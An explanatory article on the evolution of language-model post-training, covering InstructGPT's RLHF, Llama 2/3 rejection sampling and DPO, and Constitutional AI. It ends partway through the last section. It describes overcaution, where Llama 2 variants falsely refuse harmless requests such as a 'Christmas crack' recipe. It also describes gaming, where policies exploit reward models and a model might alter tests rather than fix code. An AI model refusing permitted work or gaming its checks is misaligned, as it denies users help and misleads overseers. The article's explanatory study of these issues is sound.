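# How post-training pipelines have moved away from the original RLHF recipe

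## The original recipe: InstructGPT and what it assumed

A language model first learns to predict text, in a long stage called pretraining. Post-training then turns this program that continues documents into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks. The post-training recipe most people still have in mind dates from early 2022, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's InstructGPT. The OpenAI team collected human demonstrations, fitted a reward model to human comparisons, and then ran reinforcement learning against that reward model. The general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most people first met its results in ChatGPT at the end of that year.

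Laboratories have since moved far from this recipe. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, treat InstructGPT's three steps as the canonical starting point and judge that recipes changed more in the year to June 2026 than in the three years before. Post-training has also grown. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it took 5% of the combined computing power of Anthropic and OpenAI at the start of 2024 and 55% by the end of 2026. The 2022 design also made assumptions about what would keep a model safe, most of them in its details.

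### Why a base model needs more training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model reads many documents and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make the true next token a little more likely. A model with only this training is called a base model. It has learned a great deal, but it only continues the prompts it is given.

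Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then goes straight on to text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, OpenAI's base model GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. Asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate GPT-3's failure to follow instructions, and they add that it gets the code question right about half the time and does better with careful prompting. GPT-3 often had the ability to do what was asked, but pretraining had rewarded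 only likely continuations, whether or not they carried out an instruction.

### The contractors and their three datasets

OpenAI had already tried this method on a single task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had people compare summaries of Reddit posts, trained a model to predict their choices, and then trained a summariser to score highly on that model. InstructGPT applied the same procedure to the wide range of prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted.

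The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged text that might upset people, ranked model outputs, and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers' own judgements and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Candidates also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, and the final choice was partly subjective.

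Those who passed worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. The instructions for the final evaluation define helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, with examples of each. For example, a polite reply to an email should not invent an excuse the user never mentioned, and a question built on a false premise should get a correction. When labelling the training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user above the other two, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

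| Dataset | Training prompts | Written by contractors | Sent in by customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration of a good response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The customer prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying OpenAI's models, where OpenAI notified users that it might train on their prompts. Contractors wrote most of the first set because the team needed some prompts phrased as instructions to get started, and customers of plain GPT-3 rarely wrote them. About 96% of the data was in English.

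The first dataset was used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce an example response token by token. SFT uses the same objective as pretraining, but on different text. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. SFT gets a model to respond in the right manner, but, as Stiennon and colleagues had pointed out, its objective doesn't distinguish a serious mistake, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as an unexpected synonym. Comparisons between whole responses can capture this difference.

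### The reward model

In the second step, contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking supplied between 6 and 36 comparisons, minus any ties. The team then built the reward model by replacing the last layer of a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with one that outputs a single number, the score for a given prompt and response.

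To fit the scores to the comparisons, one needs a rule that connects them. The rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a name that Ouyang and colleagues do not use but that *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, gives to the same formula. It makes the chance that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

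Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the score. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the contractor really made, and training lowers the average:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the reward model scores one response 1.8 and another 0.7. The gap is 1.1, and $1/(1+e^{-1.1})$ is about 0.75, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first response three times out of four. If the contractor preferred the first response, the loss is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29. If the contractor preferred the other one, the loss is about 1.39, and training corrects the gap three times as strongly. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2.2 means about 90%. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. This is why the researchers shifted the scale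 before reinforcement learning so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

Reward models trained on data from four of five groups of contractors predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time, and the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted one contractor's choice roughly as well as another contractor would have, but it was still wrong on more than a quarter of pairs.

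### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The third step uses no human labelers. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses, and each response sampled from it is a rollout. Here a rollout is one answer, though in later systems it can include pages of reasoning and many tool calls. The training program draws a customer prompt, the policy produces a rollout, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. InstructGPT trained its policies for 256,000 episodes, about eight for every prompt in the set.

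Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the scores to update the policy. A raw score is hard to interpret by itself because some prompts are easier than others. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward to come, and bases its updates on the advantage, which is the reward minus the prediction. It makes the tokens in a rollout more likely if the rollout did better than predicted, and less likely if it did worse.

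Too large an update is risky because the rollouts came from the old policy and are a poor guide to one that has moved far from it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced clipping for this reason. Clipping removes any incentive to push the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band, which in InstructGPT extended 0.2 on either side of 1. If a token in a good rollout had a probability of 10%, raising it to 12% improves the training objective, but raising it further in the same update adds nothing. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation, one that takes little compute, to a trust region, a zone around the old policy within which an update should stay.

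Clipping limits each step, but many small steps can still carry a policy a long way. The limit on total drift is the KL penalty, after Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The full objective, which training maximises, is:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\big]$$

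The fraction compares how likely the response is under the policy with how likely it is under the SFT model, which stays frozen as a reference. If each token in a 100-token response is about 1.35 times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model, the log ratio for the whole response is about 30, because the logarithm of 1.35 is about 0.3. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.6, which reduces a score of 1.5 to 0.9. A plainer response with a score of 1.1 and a log ratio of 5 loses only 0.1 and ends at 1.0, so the penalty moves it ahead of the first response.

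Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values for β and had people rate the results. Values of 0 and 2 both did badly, and the best were around 0.01 to 0.02.

Training on customer prompts alone made the model worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss the researchers called an alignment tax. To counter it, the last part of the objective mixes ordinary pretraining text into reinforcement learning, weighted by γ. This undid most of the loss. The researchers also tried raising β, which penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, to a hundred times its usual value. That did not undo most of the loss, so staying near the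 reference model was not enough to keep old skills.

### What the training achieved, and what it cost

The result that made the paper famous was that contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the source text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

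The preference for InstructGPT appears to be real, and not just a result of contractors grading their own work. Ouyang and colleagues brought in other contractors who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts also came from customers absent from the training data. But the preference reflects how well the model follows instructions and is weak evidence of raw ability. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, the small InstructGPT scored 55% and the large GPT-3 scored 78%.

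The safety results were more mixed. With a prompt that asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that prompt the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for maximally biased and offensive text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. On two tests of social bias it was no better than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually did what the user said, even when that could cause harm.

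InstructGPT's post-training took little compute compared with pretraining. A petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second. SFT of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, which together come to about 1.8% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

### Over-optimisation

The KL penalty is there because a reward model only approximates human judgment. If the policy is optimised too hard against it, the policy produces responses that score well for reasons no contractor would endorse. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey of the method, notes that the result can be nonsensical text. In a milder case that is easier to miss, OpenAI's researchers had seen policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers where short ones would have been better, presumably because longer answers had tended to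 be better in the comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which a higher reward-model score goes with strictly lower true quality.

Measuring this with people is expensive because it takes many new judgements at each stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they trained a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell.

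For reinforcement learning the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence from the initial policy}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The curve returns to its starting level at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than before reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the policy could be optimised further against them before the curve declined. More comparisons also helped, and with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did barely better than chance. A larger policy reached its peak at almost the same distance as a smaller one, which surprised the researchers.

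They also found that, at any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. It can be reconciled with InstructGPT's finding that a β of 0 did badly, because in a run of fixed length, a penalty that halts the drift near the peak is useful even if it doesn't raise the peak. But this is weaker protection than the formula suggests, since the penalty limits how far the policy moves without making the reward model any harder to exploit along the way.

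Later work suggests that the rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, which trains directly on preferred and rejected responses. It is still unclear how well the synthetic experiment matches real people. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a proxy and a model standing in for a human, but not the further gap between what a contractor marks as better and what people want. They also thought that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

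Researchers can remedy this by collecting new comparisons from the contractors and training a new reward model partway through, which makes the scores trustworthy again for the responses the policy now gives. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds adds $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold score. InstructGPT's design allowed for such rounds, but most of its comparisons were between responses from SFT models, with only some from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

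### Six assumptions in the design

The design of this pipeline implies six assumptions about safety, though Ouyang and colleagues do not list them. A few were only roughly true even in 2022, and later pipelines weakened all six.

1. People judged the behaviour that earned reward. The scores went back to human rankings of responses from closely related models. Nobody looked at the 256,000 rollouts themselves, however, so the judgement was already at one remove.

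2. A person could check the whole output. The researchers capped responses at 1,000 tokens, which someone can read in a few minutes, and generally told contractors to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise.

3. A penalty kept the model near a known reference. The reference was the SFT model, whose behaviour people had demonstrated, and a response that was very unlikely under it had to earn a correspondingly high score.

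4. Post-training was small beside pretraining and mostly brought out behaviour that was already there. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the public announcement, describes the process as one that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, and argues that training with under 2% of the compute and data could teach it little that was new. If that is right, a study of the base model tells you most of what the finished one can do.

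5. The preferences came from identifiable people with written instructions. An outsider could ask who they were and what the researchers had told them to value. The paper prints excerpts from the instructions, and its acknowledgements thank the contractors by name.

6. Preference training came last and shaped the whole model that shipped. No later stage could dilute it, and no part of the model had skipped it. Even here there is a loose thread, since a footnote in the same announcement says that the models customers were using had gone through a "similar but slightly different" training method, which OpenAI promised to describe later.

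### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues were frank about the fifth assumption. They write that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and they don't call these preferences human values. Nineteen of the contractors answered a demographic survey, and about three quarters of them were under 35. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

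The researchers' own views also shaped the model, since they wrote the contractors' instructions and settled the edge cases. So did OpenAI's customers, who chose the prompts. A customer may want something that its own users do not, such as a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, and the contractors could not see what a prompt was for. The customers were also an unusual group, because for most of the project they got access through a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees, which tilted the group towards the company's own networks.

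Contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, but most comparisons had only one judge, to save money. The reward model also gives each response a single score, which cannot represent both sides when two groups of people want different things. Ouyang and colleagues think that when text mainly affects a minority group, the views of people from that group might deserve more weight than an average would give them. They suggest training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, and they doubt that any single model could satisfy everyone.

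## Llama 2 and Llama 3: repeated rounds and rejection sampling

InstructGPT's team went through the three steps roughly once, and their reward model gave each response a single score. Meta changed both with Llama 2, a family of openly released models from July 2023. The company collected human comparisons every week, trained five successive versions of the chat model, and scored helpfulness and safety with separate reward models (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) described six rounds of a different loop that used no online reinforcement learning.

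Both pipelines are now outdated. Lambert and Timbers place Llama 3 in the generation of recipes just before 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central to post-training. But Meta documented this early departure from the 2022 recipe unusually well, and later pipelines, including DeepSeek-R1's, still use rejection sampling.

### Fourteen weeks of comparisons

Touvron and colleagues started with SFT, as OpenAI had. They set aside millions of examples from third-party datasets because a smaller set of carefully written examples from their own vendors worked better, and they stopped collecting these at 27,540. They then compared 180 of the human-written answers with samples from the resulting model and found that the samples were often about as good, so they moved their annotation effort from demonstrations to comparisons. They also reasoned that a model trained on demonstrations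 can write only as well as the best annotators, whereas people can judge between two answers that are both better than anything they would have written.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose between two responses from different variants of the model. The annotator also rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, the first with 5,561 and the last with 249,356. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for 33,207 prompts.

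The team used a weekly schedule because the reward model can quickly lose accuracy as the chat model's writing changes. Before training a new version, they gathered fresh comparisons between responses from the latest models. Gao and colleagues had calculated the benefit of this remedy for over-optimisation the year before.

Comparing responses got harder as the models improved. The share of pairs that annotators marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply over the 14 batches, because both responses were more often good.

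### Separate scores for helpfulness and safety

A response can be helpful but unsafe, such as an explanation of how to build a bomb. With one reward model, both the annotators and the model have to weigh helpfulness against safety in a single score. Touvron and colleagues gave annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety comparisons and trained a reward model for each. For safety, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke a bad answer and then picked the safer response. In 35% of these comparisons, both responses were unsafe. The team excluded all comparisons in which an annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, reasoning that people would prefer safer responses, so the data reflected Meta's policy as well as the annotators' preferences.

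The accuracies below are the percentages of held-out comparisons in which each reward model agreed with the annotator.

| Reward model | Comparisons | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
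| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |

The averages look poor because near-ties pull them down. On clear-cut safety cases, the safety model was right 94% of the time. The table gives uneven support for using separate models, since the safety model was bad at judging helpfulness, while the helpfulness model judged safety almost as well as the safety model did. The training mixes probably explain some of this, because the helpfulness model also learned from a good deal of safety data, while only 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness.

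Reinforcement learning still needs one score per response, so the team combined the two scores with a rule. They used the safety score if someone had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe content or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Touvron and colleagues give the example of an explanation of how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up, which scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. The rule would give this answer 0.21 if the prompt was tagged and 0.98 if it wasn't, so the tagging mattered a great deal. The threshold was a weak backup because it caught only 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's safety test set, though 89% of the responses it caught were unsafe.

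### Rejection sampling, with numbers

Meta trained the first four versions of Llama 2-Chat with rejection sampling instead of PPO. It sampled K responses to each prompt from the current model, scored them with the reward model, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring response as if a person had written it.

Suppose one in five of the current model's responses is good. The chance that ten samples are all bad is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so ten samples contain a good response about 89% of the time. With 30 samples, this rises to 99.9%. If the reward model can recognise the good response, most of the new training examples are good, even though only 20% of the model's responses are. The method helps much less with very rare behaviour. If one response in a thousand is good, ten samples contain a good one about 1% of the time, so the model has almost nothing to learn from.

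The number of samples also limits how far the chosen responses can stray from the model that produced them. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{best of } n \,\|\, \text{original}\big) \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For ten samples, the limit is ln 10 − 9/10, or about 1.4 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). For 30, it is about 2.4. Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues show that it can badly overstate the distance. If a model has only two equally likely answers, selection can at most return the better one every time, which is a shift of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, regardless of the number of samples. Beirami and colleagues also prove that the best of n samples beats a fresh sample from the original model at most n/(n+1) of the time. For ten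 samples, this is 91%, because with no ties the fresh sample has one chance in eleven of being the best of the eleven.

So K, like the KL penalty in InstructGPT, helps limit how far the model moves from its starting point. But the limit applies to the chosen responses, and a model fine-tuned on them may copy them imperfectly and change in other ways too.

### Five versions of Llama 2-Chat

The team called the successive models RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. They ran rejection sampling only on the largest model (70 billion parameters) and trained the smaller ones on the responses selected from its output.

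Up to V3, each version learned only from samples produced by the previous version. V3 was better overall but worse at writing rhyming poems. From then on, the team added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training set. They say this fixed the problem, but they give no figures.

After V4, Touvron and colleagues added PPO. They made a checkpoint with rejection sampling, ran PPO on it, and then sampled again. Rejection sampling draws many responses per prompt from a model that stays fixed until the whole dataset is ready. PPO draws only one response per prompt, but it updates the policy after every batch, so later samples reflect what the model learned from earlier ones. They add that repeated rounds reduce this difference, since rejection sampling also gets an updated model each round. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter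 model, for a total of 18 to 37 hours. The KL penalty was lighter than InstructGPT's, with a β of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

Llama 2-Chat's lead over ChatGPT depended on the judge. Meta's reward models scored it above ChatGPT from V3 onwards. The lead was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, though the final version still had a win rate above 60%. Human raters, on a different and larger set of helpfulness prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT in 36% of cases and called 31.5% ties, which is close to even. Because the prompt sets differ, the gap isn't a pure measure of bias, but it is what one would expect if a model scores unusually well on the reward model it was trained against.

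### Llama 3's loop

Meta trained Llama 3's largest model, which had 405 billion parameters, in six rounds, using a simpler loop and more data than it had used for Llama 2.

1. Annotators compared responses from two different models and graded the strength of their preference. They could then edit the better response, or prompt the model to improve it, which gave some prompts a ranking of three: edited, chosen, rejected.
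2. The team trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, leaving out pairs that annotators had found similar.
3. For each prompt, the best available chat model produced between 10 and 30 responses, and the reward model picked one.
4. The team fine-tuned the pretrained model on these picks, together with synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data.
5. They trained the result further with DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons.
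6. They averaged the parameters of models from different runs. The best models then supplied the responses for the next round.

The fourth step still has the name of supervised fine-tuning, but a model, and not a contractor, had written most of the examples.

In early experiments, training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own code did not help and could even make it worse. The team then had the model write unit tests (small programs that check other programs) for its solutions, ran them, and fed the errors back for another try. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. Running the tests provided a check on the training data from outside the model, though an incomplete one, because the model could change either the code or the test after a failure.

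### Direct preference optimisation

DPO replaced PPO in the fifth step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the same KL-penalised objective that InstructGPT used, without the pretraining term:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

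$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. With a β of 0.1, a response that scores 0.2 more than another gains a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, over the other.

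One can't compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also works backwards and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Now put the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and write $s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for its log ratio. The DPO loss is then:

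$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

This is the reward-model loss from InstructGPT with the policy's log ratios in place of the scores. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the log ratio then rises to 5 for the preferred response and falls to −6 for the rejected one, the gap is 11. Multiplying the gap by Llama 3's β of 0.1 gives 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance of preferring the first response and a loss of 0.29.

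The derivation shows that the two methods share an optimum if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. In practice they can produce different policies, because DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons and never samples from the policy as it changes. Meta favored the newest comparisons for this reason, since they came from models close to the one in training. Rafailov and colleagues had tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. The Llama 3 team also tried PPO and reported that DPO needed less compute at their scale and performed better, especially on tests of following precise instructions.

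The Llama 3 team also modified DPO to address two problems. The DPO loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two responses, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, if the rejected one falls faster. To counter this, the team added an ordinary SFT term on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2. They also excluded formatting tokens from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both responses, so the loss pushed their probability up and down at once, and the team suspected that this made some models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

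### The reward model as a filter

Llama 3 did not use online reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps producing new responses during training and learns from their scores. As Lambert and Timbers put it, the reward model "only filters". It chose the best of the 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and it also helped to grade the training data. The team kept an example as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if a Llama 3 model gave it full marks. The two graders often disagreed.

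The reward model is harder to exploit in rejection sampling than in PPO. Under PPO, a policy can move step by step towards whatever the reward model overrates, including text the starting model would never have written. Rejection sampling can only choose among responses the model already produces, so a strange but high-scoring one has to turn up by chance among 30 samples. Systematic biases still get through. If a reward model slightly favours long answers, the highest-scoring of the 30 will tend to be long, the next model will learn to write at that length, and its samples will be longer to begin with. Meta's team did see habits of this general kind, though reward model bias may not have caused them. Data from the early rounds had too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, and the team wrote rules to remove or rebalance them.

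DPO also used human judgement more directly, because it trained the model on pairs that people had ranked, with no reward model in between.

### What repeated rounds do to drift

Repeated rounds help safety by keeping the reward model accurate on the current policy's responses. Touvron and colleagues checked for over-optimisation by also scoring their models with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. They saw no sign that the two reward models' scores were diverging, and suspected that the repeated updates were helping. This is encouraging, but both reward models learned from human comparisons, so they could miss the same faults. Rounds also let safety testers find faults and have them fixed repeatedly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts per tester per hour that provoked a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds.

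The drawback of repeated rounds is that no single penalty ties the final model to the first reference model. Parameter changes don't directly accumulate from round to round. Touvron and colleagues write that each new RLHF version started again from the base model, and the Llama 3 team fine-tuned the pretrained model afresh each time. Earlier rounds still influence later ones through generated text, since the fifth model imitates the best responses of the fourth, which had imitated the best of the third. A KL penalty or DPO reference applied within a round normally measures the distance from that round's starting point, which already reflects the earlier rounds.

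Suppose, as an idealised case, that each model copies the best-of-ten responses perfectly and that the reward model's ranking never changes. Two rounds are then equivalent to picking the best of a hundred responses from the original model, and six rounds to picking the best of a million. The limit on drift rises from 1.4 nats after one round to about 12.8 after six. The actual drift was probably much lower, since fine-tuning copies imperfectly and other data went into the mix, but the training objective did not guarantee that.

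Annotators did part of what the KL penalty was meant to do, because they looked at the newest responses every round. But a comparison shows only which of two responses is better, not whether both have become worse. Touvron and colleagues partly addressed this by including the previous version among the models that annotators compared, which can reveal a decline over one round but not a slow decline over five. They discovered V3's loss of rhyming ability by reading its outputs. They then reused the best samples from every earlier version, which probably did more than any penalty to preserve earlier models' abilities in later ones.

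### Measuring helpfulness against safety

Touvron and colleagues tested whether safety training makes a model less helpful. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and trained six variants with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose a great deal while the average helpfulness score barely moved.

Individual answers look less reassuring. When asked for jokes for a comedy roast, the variants trained on up to 10% of the safety data wrote insults. The 25% variant objected and then offered some mild jokes, and the 50% and 100% variants offered none. In another prompt, the user asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her for a slice after work. The variant trained on all the safety data declined, saying that such opinions were out of place in a professional setting.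 Its helpfulness score was 0.04, compared with 0.81 for the variant trained on half the data.

The team then counted false refusals, in which a model turns down a legitimate request out of misplaced concern for safety. These were very rare on the ordinary helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data. They were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that the team had written to look dangerous. One asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, and the model refused as though it had been asked for an illegal drug. On both sets the rate rose with the amount of safety data, and Touvron and colleagues concede that their safety tuning sometimes "goes too far". Safety did therefore conflict with helpfulness, but mainly on borderline prompts that barely affected the average scores. Those scores also came from Meta's own reward models, which had been used to train the models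 being scored.

For Llama 3, Meta aimed to limit false refusals from the start. The team tracked the violation rate (how often a model breaks the safety policy on adversarial prompts) alongside the false refusal rate on borderline prompts, using more than 4,000 prompts for each capability or language. They used a single reward model instead of separate ones and balanced the two rates through the training data, adding borderline prompts with helpful answers to both SFT and DPO. Larger models distinguished adversarial from borderline prompts more easily, and the 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach similar safety. Without an external filter, the largest Llama 3 model broke the policy much less often than a competing open model, but it also refused more harmless requests. The tests are internal to Meta, and *The Llama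 3 Herd of Models* therefore does not name the competitors, so outsiders cannot check these results.

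## Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models: written principles applied by a model

Meta relied on human annotators to pick the safer of two responses when it trained Llama 2. Seven months earlier, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had described how a model could make this choice instead. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and had a language model judge which of two responses fitted them better. Researchers call these judgements AI feedback, and training with them reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

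Two years later OpenAI went further and trained its reasoning models to learn the text of the rules and work through it before they answer. Both companies now use written principles in training and publish long documents about how their models should behave.

### Critique and revision

Anthropic started with a model it had trained only for helpfulness, using ordinary RLHF. The researchers gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of these while red teaming earlier models, which means trying to get them to behave badly, and a language model had generated the rest.

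The helpful model answered each prompt. The training program then drew one of 16 principles at random and prompted the model to criticise its answer using that principle, then rewrite it in light of the criticism. The program did this four times per prompt, with a new random draw each time.

Bai and colleagues print the full sequence of critiques and revisions for a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model's first answer was to go when the store was busy and take small things such as candy and batteries. The first critique was that this was practical help with a crime, and the first revision called stealing unethical and suggested food banks. The second critique described that answer as perfect. The third was that the discouragement should be firmer, so the revision added a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth was that talk of illegality might be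 too intense for young children, and the last revision dropped any mention of the law. One of the 16 principles covers content inappropriate for young children, which probably explains the last change, since nothing in the prompt suggested that a child was asking.

The example is fairly typical. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed little. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. With large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made no noticeable difference to harmlessness scores. The researchers kept the critiques because these might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

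They then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions from all four steps. To keep the model helpful, they mixed in the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts. Each training example contained only a prompt and a response, without the principles or critiques.

### Comparisons made by a model

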